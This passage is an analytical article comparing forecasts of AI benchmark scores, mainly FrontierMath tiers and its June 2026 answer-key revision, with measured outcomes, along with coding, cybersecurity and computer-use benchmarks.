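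Tier 3 problems also made up a larger share of the competition (70%) than of the full benchmark (40%). Adjusting for this raises the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment predicts 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjustment is hard to trust. Epoch AI's analyst estimated a human baseline of 30% to 50% and thought AI would probably be clearly above it by the end of 2025. The best AI score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, near the middle of that range.

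### Who has access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems of Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed OpenAI's score for o3 but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before finishing its own evaluation, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

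OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted to see whether OpenAI would put such an agreement in writing.

When GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI had the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 and the other 20 Tier 4 problems, so it is possible to check whether OpenAI's models had learned the solutions. If they had, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

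| System and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. The Tiers 1–3 difference is in the direction that leaked solutions would produce, but chance alone would produce one that large about one time in six. The Tier 4 difference is in the opposite direction.

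The Tier 4 check is the stronger of the two because OpenAI doesn't have even the text of the 20 held-out problems. But those 20 may be easier than the other 28, which could hide a moderate advantage from access. Anthropic, which has no such access, later reached 88% on Tier 4, and this is the best sign that high scores don't depend on it. Access may still have helped OpenAI, but a large effect now looks unlikely.

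### The best scores so far

At launch, all six models that Epoch AI tested solved less than 2% of the problems. OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3 in a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, slightly above the 24% baseline that respondents to the forecasting survey saw. OpenAI also reported 51.7% for GPT-5.5, according to *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to systems-analysis.ru. Scores jumped in June 2026, when Epoch AI replaced the original problems (v1) with a corrected version (v2). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on v2.

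The Tier 4 series starts with o4-mini, which led when the betting market Manifold opened *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then took the record by one problem. According to AgentWiki's *Frontier Math*, the highest v1 score is from Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates AI agents on research problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same score for that model as an Epoch AI run listed in *FrontierMath Tier 4* on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results.

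| Problems | Date | System | Best score | Evaluator | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Six models | under 2% | Epoch AI | early set of 119 |
| Tiers 1–3 | December 2024 | o3 | 25.2% | OpenAI | early set of 180 |
| Tiers 1–3 | later run | o3 | about 18.7% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| Tiers 1–3 | end of 2025 | best to date | 40.7% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| Tiers 1–3 | early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Epoch AI | v1 |
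| Tiers 1–3 | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 51.7% | OpenAI | v1 |
| Tiers 1–3 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Epoch AI | v2 |
| Tiers 1–3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.0% | OpenAI | v2 |
| Tier 4 | July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | 6.25% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| Tier 4 | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| Tier 4 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| Tier 4 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Epoch AI | v1 |
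| Tier 4 | early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI | v1 |
| Tier 4 | May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | unclear | v1 |
| Tier 4 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Epoch AI | v2 |
| Tier 4 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Epoch AI; also listed by OpenAI | v2 |
| Tier 4 | 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | Epoch AI, according to LLM Reference | v2 |

The 100% score is less well documented than the others. LLM Reference takes it from a row in Epoch AI's downloadable data, but *AI in math*, Epoch AI's list of its mathematics publications, has no entry about it and none later than 18 September. The score is still plausible, since Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, one short of a perfect score. Even without the 100%, Tier 4 can hardly separate the strongest systems any longer.

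### How evaluators, tools and attempts change the score

OpenAI's figure for o3 is more than six points above Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing time, and notes that the two organisations used different problems. OpenAI's 180 problems came from an earlier version of the benchmark in which about 25% were Tier 3, against 40% in the completed set. The hardest problems therefore made up a smaller share of OpenAI's test, which probably explains some of the gap.

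Tool use can affect a score more than who runs the evaluation. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on its first attempt when told to use Python. That is higher than OpenAI's original figure for o3, a larger model.

Google's co-mathematician scored 48% on Tier 4, while the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model scored 19% on its own, according to AgentWiki. Digital Applied notes that the co-mathematician ran without the computing limits that applied to other systems. A forecasting question that caps computing costs might therefore have to exclude its score, the highest on v1.

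Extra attempts raise a model's score by a few points. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in the ChatGPT web app and six in Epoch AI's standard setup, but not all the same ones. Each run alone gives a score of 13%, while counting every problem solved in either run gives 17%. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 38% of Tier 4 problems in at least one of ten runs, which only matched the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro's score in its single evaluation.

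A milder form of the same selection affects published scores. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives each model's best result at any effort setting. In Epoch AI's runs, Astra's best result came at medium effort, according to LLM Reference. On a test this small, picking the best of several results favours a setting that scored well by chance.

Technical failures can lower a score too. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro, connection errors persisted through at least ten retries on 10 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 3 of the 48 in Tier 4, and Epoch AI marked these as wrong. Solving all three of those Tier 4 problems would have raised the model's Tier 4 score from 18.8% to 25%. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens, but it reran only a selection of recent strong models, so scores from before and after the change are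 not quite comparable, even on identical problems.

Epoch AI reports an uncertainty of about 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 and about 6 points for its score on Tier 4. If a Tier 4 forecast misses by only five points, it is hard to tell whether the forecast or the measurement was wrong.

### The revision of June 2026

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It also removed 5 problems from Tiers 1–3, leaving 295, and 7 from Tier 4, leaving 43. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed.

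Early human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied. But a second review of 35 problems for the original paper had found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions, which suggested a higher rate.

When the reference answer is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly gets no point. These errors kept the highest possible v1 score well below 100%. The revision left only 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) unchanged. If systems earned no points on the rest, GPT-5.5's score of 51.7% would mean that it solved about 90% of the unchanged problems. The highest possible score was probably somewhat higher than 57%, because a problem can contain an error and still have a usable answer.

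Epoch AI reports that the ranking of models stayed similar on v2 while scores rose across the board. Four systems have Tier 4 scores on both versions, drawn here from Epoch AI, Digital Applied and LLM Reference:

| System | Tier 4, v1 | Tier 4, v2 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 19.5% | about +7 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 35% | 72.5% | about +37 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 78.0% | about +38 |
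| AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% | about +28 |

The corrections can't account for all of these gains. GPT-5.5 Pro's scores correspond to 19 of 48 problems on v1 and 32 of 41 on v2, a gain of 13. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so GPT-5.5 Pro must have newly solved at least one problem that had not changed. Ordinary variation between runs could explain this, as could a different evaluator, since LLM Reference has no record of who ran the v1 test. The co-mathematician solved eight more problems on v2, few enough that the corrections could account for all of them.

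The best Tier 4 score rose by 79 points between the end of 2025 and Astra's result in September 2026. The strong systems tested on both versions scored 28 to 38 points higher on the new one, so the change of version accounts for between a third and a half of the rise. Measured in logits, the share is about a quarter to a third. The lower end of each range seems safer because part of GPT-5.5 Pro's gain is unexplained.

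The share looks larger for Tiers 1–3, but the evidence is weaker. The closest comparison is between GPT-5.5, which scored 51.7% on v1, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 87.7% on v2 according to Digital Applied. That 36-point gap is about three quarters of the rise from 40.7% at the end of 2025 to 89.0% in July 2026, but some of it must come from the difference between the two models. GPT-5.5 Pro's score is also slightly higher than the 87% Epoch AI reported for Claude Fable 5 when ranking it first, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

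The underlying progress is still real. On v2 alone, GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scores 19.5% and Astra scores 97.6%. GPT-5 Pro gained little from the revision, presumably because it could not solve most of the corrected problems anyway. Stronger systems had been losing more points to the errors, so much of the progress made in early 2026 was missing from v1 scores and appeared all at once in v2. A Tier 4 forecast made on v1 but resolved on v2 could therefore be about 30 points too low even if the forecaster had judged AI progress correctly.

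## FrontierMath forecasts compared with the scores

Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, so the revision can't explain errors in forecasts for the end of 2025. There is only one score to compare those forecasts with, the 40.7% that Epoch AI recorded on Tiers 1–3. Most forecasts for later dates were made before the revision, and some of them look too low against one version's scores and too high against the other's.

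### The end of 2025: a survey interrupted by o3

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran its survey from 30 November 2024, the month FrontierMath came out, to 20 January 2025. Two researchers from the forecasting group AI Futures Project also worked on it. Five questions were about benchmarks, four were about the risk categories OpenAI used to rate its own models, and two were about AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. Respondents gave a median and, if they wished, an 80% interval. They could skip any question, and 353 of the 421 respondents answered the one on FrontierMath, where 132 gave a valid interval.

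The early respondents had good reasons to forecast low scores. The best score at the time was 2%, and the survey's background material described mathematicians' reactions to the problems. One of them, Terence Tao, thought that in the near term the only way to solve such problems without a real expert would be to pair someone like a graduate student with AI and algebra software. In December, OpenAI announced o3, and the survey's baseline rose to 24%.

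Epoch AI describes the median before this announcement as "around 30% below" the outcome and the median after it as "around 10% too high". These figures must be percentage points, which puts the early median at about 11% and the late one at about 50%. If they were percentages of the 40.7% outcome, the early median would have been about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% had already exceeded the early median.

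A mixture of these two groups could easily produce the pooled median of 40%. According to AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard had forecast before o3 and 275 after it. Suppose the split was similar on the FrontierMath question, and that almost all of the early forecasts were below 40%. The early group then accounts for a third of all the answers, all of them below 40%. For half of all answers to be below 40%, another sixth must come from the late group, which is a quarter of that group:

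(1/2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/4

The pooled median would then be close to the late group's lower quartile. This is consistent with the figures, since a quarter of a group with a median of 50% could quite plausibly forecast less than 40%.

The 0.7-point error is therefore a poor measure of how well the respondents understood FrontierMath. The early group's median was about 30 points too low and the late group's was about 10 points too high, so the accuracy of the pooled 40% median depended on how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement. If AI Digest had closed the survey before Christmas, the median would have been much lower, and if it had opened the survey in January, the median would have been about 50%.

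The late forecasts were still much more accurate than the early ones, whose error was about three times as large in percentage points and more than four times as large in logits. About half of the late group's overestimate could come from the 24% baseline, which was about five points above Epoch AI's own result for o3.

The leaderboard, which covers all the questions, also suggests that late respondents had an advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project finished 41st overall and 8th among those who answered before o3 was announced, so only 8 of the top 41 were early respondents. If timing had made no difference, there would have been about 14. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, registered her answers on 13 December, about a week before the announcement, and still finished third. In her review of those forecasts, she writes that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark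 except FrontierMath.

The intervals show that some early respondents were less surprised than their group's low medians suggest. About 31 of the 132 intervals missed the outcome of 40.7%. If a third of the intervals, about 44, came from early respondents, at least 13 of those must have contained the outcome, which means they allowed for a very large jump.

Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task before 2030 tended to give higher FrontierMath forecasts than other respondents. Across the survey's five benchmarks, however, the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39).

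### Other forecasts for the same date

Epoch AI's reviewer had also made his own forecast in May 2025, when he expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year. He still thinks 75% would not have been an unreasonable forecast. He reasoned that about a quarter of the problems were undergraduate level and half were graduate level, so a system that could do most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%.

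He now thinks he made two mistakes. The tiers do not cleanly separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also read too much into o3's sudden jump. He does not mention that the completed set also had more Tier 3 problems than the early version he described, with Tiers 1 and 2 making up only about 60% of it. His argument, applied to the completed set, gives a forecast nearer 60% than 75%.

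Prediction markets went through a similar swing. Manifold's first market on the question had narrow bands at the bottom of the scale and a single band for everything from 30% to 100%. By 18 January 2025, traders gave that top band an 89% chance, so it was no longer possible to tell from the prices whether they expected 35% or 90%. Manifold then opened a second market with better bands. When a sweepstakes version closed on 12 February, its 14 traders gave a 38% chance to a score of 65% or more and a 21% chance to a score between 50% and 65%, which implies a median of about 56%. In the same month, the median forecast on Metaculus, from 15 people, was the 65.7% described earlier, 25 points above the actual score.

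By late October, traders had moved too far the other way. The best score was 29%, and the 113 traders in Manifold's main market gave a 57% chance to a final score below 35%. They gave 9% to the band from 40% to 45%, where the outcome fell, and 18% to anything higher. Their median was between 29% and 35%, so they expected little or no further progress by the end of the year. The score instead rose by almost 12 points. Traders had given about a one in four chance to a score of 40% or more, so the miss was not shocking, but their median was 6 to 12 points too low with only two months to go.

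The Metaculus forecasters also lowered their estimate, from 65.7% to 42.4%, which was less than two points above the outcome. The later figure, from 22 forecasters, was probably made much nearer the deadline, so it isn't fair to compare it with forecasts made a year ahead.

Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No. One reason listed there for a lower probability was that "error rate is probably 10%". The revision later affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, so a score above 85% was probably impossible on the original set. The wrong answer keys may have made the highest forecasts for 2025 less reasonable than they looked, but they don't explain why a forecast of 50% was too high, because GPT-5.5 reached 51.7% on the same problems only four months later.

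### What the expert panel expected by the end of 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it every month. Its experts were chosen more carefully than the AI Digest respondents. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing.

In the first survey, Murphy and colleagues asked participants to forecast the highest FrontierMath score on Tiers 1–3 by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Each participant gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The baseline was 19%, the score Epoch AI had measured for o4-mini. Participants also saw a breakdown of the tiers that put only a quarter of the problems in Tier 3, although the completed set had 40%. If this affected their forecasts, it should have raised them.

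Experts and the public both made forecasts for the end of 2025 that were too low. The median expert predicted 31% and the median member of the public 27%, but the actual score was 40.7%. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 27.3% to 37.5%, so at least three quarters of the experts had medians below the actual score. Still, the typical expert's 75th percentile was 41.3%, which implies slightly more than a one in four chance of a score at least as high as the actual one.

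These experts had about half a year more information than the AI Digest respondents, yet their median was further from the outcome than the pooled 40%. It was too low by about as much as the median of the respondents who had seen the o3 result was too high. The different baseline scores the two groups had seen probably contributed to these errors. The late AI Digest respondents had just seen the best score jump from 2% to 24%. LEAP participants saw a best score of 19%, with no sign that it had changed since April, and expected it to rise by 12 points, but it rose by almost 22.

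### The end of 2026

AI Digest's next survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, asked about Tier 4, then the part of FrontierMath with more room for improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the models tested by that month had together solved 17 of the 48 private problems (35%), and the best single score was 31%.

Manifold opened a market on the same question, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. The prices on two dates were:

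| Best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 | 23 February 2026 | 9 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 30–40% | 4% | 3% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

The February prices on Manifold imply a median forecast of about 64%, and the May prices imply about 68%. Traders therefore expected the best score to double during the year, but in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, in a range they had given a 4% chance on both dates.

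The market has not resolved because its deadline is 31 December 2026. The top band will win if Astra's result counts, since a later system cannot lower the best score. Eli Lifland, who makes the final decision, must judge whether the corrected problems are of "comparable difficulty" to the old ones and whether the run met the other conditions. The rules cap computing cost at human wages, but this is unlikely to be an obstacle because a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks.

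The choice of benchmark version matters much more. Epoch AI posted its notice about errors two days after the May prices. Errors affected 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, so even a flawless system might have scored only somewhat above 60% on them. The traders' median of 68% was near or above that limit, so it could well have been too high for the original problems, although it was 30 points too low for the corrected ones. The rules allowed for an updated version, but early reviews had found so few errors that traders had no good reason to expect a change this large.

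The revision suddenly changed traders' expectations. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lets traders bet on whether the top scores on Epoch AI's leaderboard will pass certain levels. On 9 May, its prices implied about a 16% chance that the best Tier 4 score would reach 80% in 2026. By 16 June, four days after the revision, traders put the chance at 98.9%. The June figure is barely a forecast, because Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version that month.

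Manifold traders made a much bolder forecast for Tiers 1–3 in the same market. On 19 April, when the best score was about 50%, they gave an 86% chance that it would reach 80% by the end of the year. It did so within two months, but the traders were also lucky, because a score of 80% may not have been possible until Epoch AI corrected the problems.

Cotra forecast a score of about 80% on Tiers 1–3 for the end of 2026. She started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The top index value was 154 and rising by about 15.5 points a year, so she expected 169 by December. That value corresponded to about 85% on Tiers 1–3, which she lowered slightly because progress tends to slow as a benchmark approaches saturation. Epoch AI has since recorded 87% on the corrected version of the benchmark, so her forecast is already about seven points too low, and her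 unadjusted figure about two.

Metaculus' question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered four benchmarks, had a deadline at the start of September 2026, and drew 143 forecasters. Metaculus settled three parts with a score and annulled the Tier 4 part, most likely because Epoch AI had revised the benchmark. Forecasters were predicting the number of Tier 4 problems that a system would solve, and the revision cut the private set from 48 problems to 41. A system that solved 40 problems in September had solved almost all of the new set, while 40 on the old set would have been 83%. Results on the old and new sets can't be converted simply, because Epoch AI had also corrected other problems.

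Depending on the version, the forecasts would have counted as severe underestimates or as rather uninformative ones. The annulment meant they were not scored, but scoring them would have mixed up errors about AI with errors in the answer keys.

### 2027 and 2030

LEAP provides the longest forecasts of FrontierMath scores. These are its results for Tiers 1–3:

| Deadline and group | Median forecast | Middle half of the group's medians | Typical 25th to 75th percentile |
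|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, experts | 31% | 27.3–37.5% | 23.3–41.3% |
| End of 2025, public | 27% | 22–35% | 20–35% |
| End of 2027, experts | 55% | 41.3–70% | 38–70% |
| End of 2027, public | 38% | 28–50% | 28–50% |
| End of 2030, experts | 75% | 60–90% | 51.6–93% |
| End of 2030, public | 50% | 35–70% | 36–65% |

The third column shows how much participants disagreed with each other. The last column shows the typical participant's own uncertainty, as a range from the median of everyone's 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles. The two ranges are similar by coincidence, and for the public's 2027 forecast they are the same.

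Murphy and colleagues describe the superforecasters' predictions as similar to the experts'. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters expected much less progress on MATH than experts did. The public expected far less progress on FrontierMath than either group, and its median forecast for 2030 was 25 points below the experts' (p < 0.001). Lack of effort does not seem to explain the gap, because members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than those who had not.

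In their written explanations, participants with high forecasts often pointed to earlier benchmarks. One noted that the best MATH score had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, and thought a jump to above 70% or 80% on FrontierMath was plausible by 2028. Others expected gains from letting models compute for longer, or thought that mathematics suited current training methods because a program can check the answers.

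People with low forecasts doubted that enough good mathematical training data existed, or that AI companies would care about the benchmark for long. Some thought the fastest progress was already over. A mathematician on the panel was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". A FrontierMath score only partly tests that broader doubt, since models do not have to prove their answers. But the pessimistic explanations have predicted the score poorly. On the original problems alone, the best score rose from 29% in August 2025 to 51.7% in April 2026.

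On the corrected problems, Epoch AI's score of 87% for Claude Fable 5 is 32 points above the experts' median forecast for the end of 2027 and 12 points above their median forecast for the end of 2030. OpenAI's latest figure is 89.0%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 23% of experts whose median forecast for 2030 was at least 90% have been the closest so far, although they expected such a score to take more than four years longer.

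These comparisons may not decide LEAP's question, because its rule differs from Manifold's. If Epoch AI changes the tasks, the Forecasting Research Institute will commission a test of new models on the original problems, as they stood in April 2025. If that is impossible, the institute will decide the outcome with the help of at least three outside experts. The highest possible score on the original problems was probably only somewhat above 57%, so even a perfect system might not reach 75%.

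The experts' forecast for 2030 already looks too low on the corrected problems, but it could officially turn out too high. Their 55% forecast for 2027 could end up almost exactly right. Neither result would be much evidence of how well they foresaw AI progress, because nobody on the panel was trying to predict how many answer keys were wrong. Whether the public's forecasts turn out too low doesn't depend on the version in this way. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original problems, which was the public's median forecast for the end of 2030.

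In December 2024, less than a week before the o3 announcement, prices in Manifold's market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a median date of 2028 and about a 20% chance of success by the end of 2026. By 12 July 2025, the median had moved to late 2026. Claude Fable 5 passed 80% in June 2026, on the corrected version of the benchmark. The December 2024 median was therefore about two years too late, and the July 2025 median was only a few months too late.

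The July market prices date from about the same time as LEAP's first survey, so the traders and experts had nearly the same evidence. The 41 traders thought a score of 80% by the end of 2026 was more likely than not, while the median expert expected 55% by the end of 2027. The traders' forecast was much closer to the scores on the corrected problems. This is not enough to conclude that small markets beat expert panels, because traders on the same site were about 15 points too high in February 2025 and too low that October.

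### Forecasts one year ahead and five years ahead

The next table lists the forecasts whose median is known or can be estimated. A positive error means the forecast was too low. Outcomes for the end of 2025 are final and use the original problems. Outcomes for later dates are the best scores Epoch AI has measured so far on the corrected problems, so their errors can only rise unless a question resolves on the original problems.

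| Forecast | Best score at the time | Median | Outcome | Error, in points | Error, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiers 1–3, end of 2025** | | | | | |
| AI Digest survey, all respondents | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| AI Digest survey, before o3 | 2% | about 11% | 40.7% | about +30 | about +1.7 |
| AI Digest survey, after o3 | 24% | about 50% | 40.7% | about −10 | about −0.4 |
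| Manifold, February 2025 | 24% | about 56% | 40.7% | about −15 | about −0.6 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 24% | 65.7% | 40.7% | −25.0 | −1.03 |
| Author of Epoch AI's review, May 2025 | 19% | above 50% | 40.7% | below −9 | below −0.4 |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | 19% | 31% | 40.7% | +9.7 | +0.42 |
| LEAP public, summer 2025 | 19% | 27% | 40.7% | +13.7 | +0.62 |
| Manifold, October 2025 | 29% | 29–35% | 40.7% | +6 to +12 | +0.2 to +0.5 |
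| Metaculus, later estimate | not dated | 42.4% | 40.7% | −1.7 | −0.07 |
| **End of 2026** | | | | | |
| Cotra, Tiers 1–3 | 40.7% | about 80% | 87% so far | about +7 | about +0.5 |
| Manifold, Tier 4, February 2026 | 31% | about 64% | 97.6% so far | about +33 | about +3.1 |
| Manifold, Tier 4, May 2026 | about 40% | about 68% | 97.6% so far | about +30 | about +3.0 |
| **Tiers 1–3, end of 2027** | | | | | |
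| LEAP experts | 19% | 55% | 87% so far | +32 | +1.7 |
| LEAP public | 19% | 38% | 87% so far | +49 | +2.4 |
| **Tiers 1–3, end of 2030** | | | | | |
| LEAP experts | 19% | 75% | 87% so far | +12 | +0.8 |
| LEAP public | 19% | 50% | 87% so far | +37 | +1.9 |
| **Date of a score of 80%** | | | | | |
| Manifold, December 2024 | 2% | 2028 | June 2026 | about −2 years | |
| Manifold, July 2025 | about 19% | late 2026 | June 2026 | a few months early | |

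In the last row, "early" means the event came before the median date. The Tier 4 errors are very large in logits partly because 97.6% is so close to 100%. If Astra had solved one fewer problem, they would be about 0.7 logits smaller.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores made about a year ahead missed in both directions. Those made just before o3 were far too low, and many made in the following months were too high. This shows how strongly forecasts depended on the latest result, but all of them predicted the same score, so they can't show how one-year forecasts usually turn out. The Tier 4 forecasts for 2026 missed by more, but the revision could explain most or all of that error.

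The longer forecasts are all too low on the corrected problems, but none of them is due yet and they all come from one panel. The panel's experts give the best comparison between short and long forecasts, because the same people forecast all three dates. Their forecast for half a year ahead was about 10 points too low. Their median forecast for 2027 is already 32 points below the best score on the corrected problems, with more than a year to go. The best score on the original problems is still about three points below that median, so the 32-point error depends on the correction of the problems.

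We can check the pace of progress the experts expected against scores on the original problems, without the new version. Their median forecasts rise by 12 points (0.5 logits) a year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, and by less than 7 points (0.3 logits) a year after that. The best score on the original problems rose by 11 points (0.44 logits) in the first four months of 2026, almost as much as the experts had expected in a year. OpenAI measured the April score, but Epoch AI's own score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro is already a gain of more than 9 points. The experts had expected progress to slow soon after 2025, but it had not slowed by the time of the last scores on the original problems.

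## Forecasts for coding, cybersecurity, computer-use and task-length benchmarks

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly right, also forecast scores on four benchmarks outside mathematics. Their median was about right for one, too high for another and too low for the other two. Other forecasts for coding and for the length of tasks that AI can complete are harder to judge, because the outcomes often depend on a handful of tasks or on how the test was run.

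### Four benchmarks, one year ahead

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. The starting code scores 0, and a solution by human experts scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix reported problems in real Python projects. Cybench takes its tasks from professional hacking competitions, where the aim is to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.

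The baselines, medians, outcomes and coverage below come from Epoch AI. The errors and skill are calculated from them, and a positive error again means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome, end of 2025 | Error | Error, in logits | Skill against no change | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | | 0.94 | 86.6% of 149 |
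| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | −0.55 | 0.73 | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +1.03 | 0.57 | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | +0.57 | 0.74 | 85.8% of 127 |

The Cybench miss is too large to be due to chance. Ajeya Cotra notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and its Claude Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of them. The sampling error on 39 tasks is about 6 points, and counting the missing task as a failure would lower the score only from 82% to 80%. The outdated baseline was ten points too low, which might account for up to half of the error.

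The OSWorld result is less clear. Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3%, which would have made the forecast only about 6 points too low, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The benchmark's maintainers also replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data. Respondents were therefore extrapolating from scores on a test that had changed somewhat by the time of the outcome.

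On RE-Bench, the error of 0.03 is smaller than the uncertainty in the outcome. The outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, so the true best score could have been well above the forecast. The survey's notes gave a maximum score for each problem, averaging 1.82, but some respondents forecast more than that.

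The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was too high. Its skill is 0.73 when measured from a baseline of 55%, but only 0.23 when measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open, because the best score then rose by just nine points in a year. The forecast was also slightly above 87%, the share of problems that at least one model had solved across all of Epoch AI's own runs.

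Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Their mean accuracy score across the five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others (higher is better). This difference is very small, given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

### Intervals that were wide enough, and intervals that could not be

Across FrontierMath and the four benchmarks in the table, 557 of the 684 valid 80% intervals (81%) contained the outcome, almost exactly the expected share. The figure for OSWorld probably dates from before the correction, so the true total may be a little lower. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. With just five outcomes, the close match could also be luck. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that people who forecast benchmarks a year ahead are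 generally overconfident.

In late 2024, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to give 90% intervals for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He examined the answers a few months later in *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025), long before he could grade them. He could already tell that many would be wrong, because readers had given narrow intervals that were far apart.

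One of Carlini's questions asked what share of human participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a programming contest. Respondents gave 90% intervals, but no value lies inside more than half of them, so at most half can contain the outcome. An answer of "0 to 100" would have been certain to contain it. He reports the same overconfidence on all of the questions.

Carlini's readers were forecasting two to six years ahead and the AI Digest respondents about one year ahead, which may explain much of the difference. People seem to know roughly how uncertain they are about next year's scores but not how quickly that uncertainty grows. I infer this from only two self-selected groups, however. Carlini's method also can't show whether the forecasts were too low or too high. He saw overconfidence both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought it was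 a passing fad.

### Five problems out of fifteen

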